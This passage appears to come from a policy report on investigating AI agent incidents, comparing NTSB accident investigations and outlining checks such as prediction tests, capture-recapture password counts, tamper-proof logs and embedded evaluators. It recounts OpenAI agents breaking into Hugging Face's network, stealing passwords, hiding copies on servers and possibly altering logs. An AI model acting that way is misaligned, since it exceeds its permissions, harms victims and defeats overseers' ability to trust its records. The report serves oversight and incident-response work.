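### How air accident investigators use the manufacturer

American air accident investigators have long drawn on manufacturers' knowledge without letting manufacturers run the investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has only a few hundred staff and can't employ an expert on every engine and wing, so it makes the manufacturer, the airline and others with relevant knowledge "parties" to the investigation. Their engineers join the Board's working groups, help examine the wreckage and see the facts as they emerge.

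The engineers work under the Board's investigator in charge. A party must send technical staff, not lawyers or insurers, to represent it, and it can't release information from the investigation without permission. Parties may submit their own view of what happened, but they have no part in the Board's analysis or its decision on probable cause. US law also keeps the Board's report out of lawsuits for damages, so engineers have somewhat less reason to worry that what they say will cost their employer money.

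A party that breaks the rules can lose its place in the investigation. In 2018 the Board, which also investigates some road accidents, removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company released information about it. In 2024 the Board stopped sharing information with Boeing about its investigation of a door panel that blew off an airliner, because Boeing had discussed the investigation with reporters. Losing access hurts a manufacturer because it wants to know what went wrong with its aircraft and to have a chance to correct mistakes in the investigators' account.

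In July and August, OpenAI set the dates in scope, supplied the data, reviewed the draft and could have ended the visits. Under a party system, the roles would have been almost reversed. OpenAI's engineers would have worked for the investigators, and the company would have had to ask to stay involved.

RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study the NTSB commissioned, criticized the air accident system. It found that parties to a major investigation often expect to be sued over the accident. They therefore have a reason to steer investigators away from their own products, and they get early access to facts that could help them in court. RAND thought this conflict of interest could threaten the integrity of high-stakes investigations. The Board's staff was also overworked, so the Board had few ways to check what the parties told it.

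RAND recommended keeping the parties and giving the Board more independent help, for example from universities and government laboratories. That approach suits AI well, because a board that shut OpenAI out would have had to work out for itself that PHASEONE was the name of an agent. But an AI board that copied the party system without hiring people who could interpret transcripts would have the same weakness RAND found. It would probably be worse off than the NTSB, which can examine wreckage in its own hangar.

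The comparison is also incomplete, because the Board investigates stationary wreckage after a crash, whereas an AI authority may need answers while the agent is still collecting passwords.

### How a novice can judge an expert

A duty officer who has to make a decision in that situation is what the philosopher Alvin Goldman called a novice. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he asks how someone without specialist knowledge can decide between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

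- the arguments the experts give for their own view and against the other's
- whether additional experts agree with them
- what people who assess expertise think of them, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their past record.

Goldman is cautious about judging experts by their arguments. A novice usually can't tell whether a technical argument is sound, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps avoiding them. This is evidence, though it favours people who respond quickly in debate. In Houston in 2010, Chu's advisers were to some extent novices about BP's well, and they did best when they made BP explain its assumptions and plan for the worst case.

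Agreement among experts can also mislead, because people who merely repeat their leader's view add no evidence to it. If a developer's security chief, chief scientist and lawyers all give an authority the same reassuring answer, they probably amount to a single source. A victim's security team that reached the same conclusion from its own records would provide much stronger evidence.

The last kind of evidence is the most useful here because some expert claims become easy to check with time. A novice who can't follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse can still look at the sky on the day. Similarly, anyone watching a network can check a developer's claim that an agent's traffic will stop within ten minutes, though nobody outside the company can quickly check a claim that the agent was "not malicious".

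### Checks that work during an emergency

An authority can therefore begin by asking the developer's engineers to predict the effects of what they do. Before the engineers cancel a set of passwords, they say which servers should go quiet and how soon, and the authority watches from the victims' side. If the servers go quiet, the authority has some reason to believe what the engineers say next. If the servers stay active, the engineers may be lying or may not understand their own network, or the agent may have changed its methods. The authority doesn't need to know which before it widens the response.

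The authority can also withhold some facts to check the developer's answers. Suppose victims have found 20 stolen passwords in their own records. The authority asks the developer for every password the agent took, without showing it the victims' list. The developer returns 30, of which 15 are on that list, so it has found three quarters of the passwords the victims know about. If it has also found three quarters of all the stolen passwords, the total is about 40. The two lists together contain 35 different passwords, so about five are probably still missing.

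Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but here they may not be. A password that an agent used only once and quietly could easily escape both, in which case the true number missing is higher than the estimate. Even so, the officer learns within minutes that the developer's list is incomplete, whatever the reason. The developer has to submit its list before seeing the victims' list, since otherwise it could return all 20 of their passwords and look thorough. OpenAI and Hugging Face followed this order on 20 July, probably by accident, when OpenAI said which credentials it had found and Hugging Face then replied that it had replaced two of them.

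Counting copies is harder. If an agent has hidden one copy on one of 400 servers, inspecting 40 at random will miss it nine times out of ten. Random checks are good for testing whether records are broadly complete, but they can't show that no copies remain. To establish that, the authority has to inspect every machine that could hold a copy, or block the machines it hasn't inspected.

Agents' logs need protection from the start. An authority can require developers to copy the logs, as the agents work, to storage that neither the agents nor the company's ordinary staff can change. If OpenAI had done this in July, the investigators would have had much less reason to wonder what agents might have altered before 20 July. Outside storage wouldn't catch a result that an agent had faked before it was logged. It would also attract thieves, so the copies should be encrypted and opened only in an emergency.

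Observers are also useful, as in the Birch example, if they can read what is on the screen. Each of these checks takes minutes or hours, and none requires knowing why the agent misbehaved, which the authority can work out after the agent has stopped.

### Checks that have to wait

After the emergency, investigators can compare the developer's account with all its records, question staff separately, search the training data and try to make the model misbehave again under controlled conditions. They can also check how often what the engineers said during the emergency was right, which would give the next duty officer the track record that Goldman's novice needs.

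These checks can't help contain the incident they examine, but a company that expects them has more reason to tell the truth at the time. That incentive works only if the investigators may ask what managers knew and when. The July agreement didn't cover that question, so an OpenAI employee who had given a misleading answer on 20 July would have had little to fear from METR and Redwood.

METR wants companies to record every serious case of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions, and to have outsiders lead or thoroughly review the investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 such cases by May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. With that many cases, a standing body could practise on minor ones and learn how each company's logs work before it had to rely on them in an emergency.

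### Evaluators who are already inside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators who would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both commitments are voluntary, and either company could narrow or withdraw its own.

An evaluator who already had a desk, a login and some knowledge of the systems would have been very useful in July. The visiting investigators needed three trips over almost three weeks to get a nearly complete set of transcripts, and the safeguards on OpenAI's own model initially hindered their analysis. An embedded evaluator could have settled both problems in advance and might have heard about the message board in May from the team that found it. Embedding an evaluator would also let an outsider check the developer's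 account during an emergency, when the authority would otherwise depend on the developer for almost everything it knows.

Outsiders who work inside a company for months may come to see things as the company does, and may hesitate to embarrass colleagues they like. Nuclear regulators face this problem with inspectors based at a plant, and the US regulator reassigns its resident inspectors after a few years. AI companies should expect to rotate the outsiders who work inside them too.

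Evaluators are also a security risk. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had been probing its systems, and that around the same time it had accidentally exposed unpublished evaluation data through a flaw in a public website. The data was supposed to come only from less sensitive models, but some sensitive data had been included by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR. A developer can reasonably cite this as a reason to keep the records on its own premises and have evaluators read them there, but it is a poor reason to keep evaluators out, given what OpenAI's own agents did to OpenAI's network.

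How much the pledges are worth depends on terms that a law could set. The evaluator should be able to contact the authority without the company's permission, and to publish findings with only real security details and trade secrets removed. Someone other than the company should settle disputes over what qualifies for removal. The company shouldn't be able to choose the evaluator or dismiss one for a critical report. It should also have to give the evaluator access to internal research models. Otherwise, it could keep every promise about its released products while nobody watched a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.
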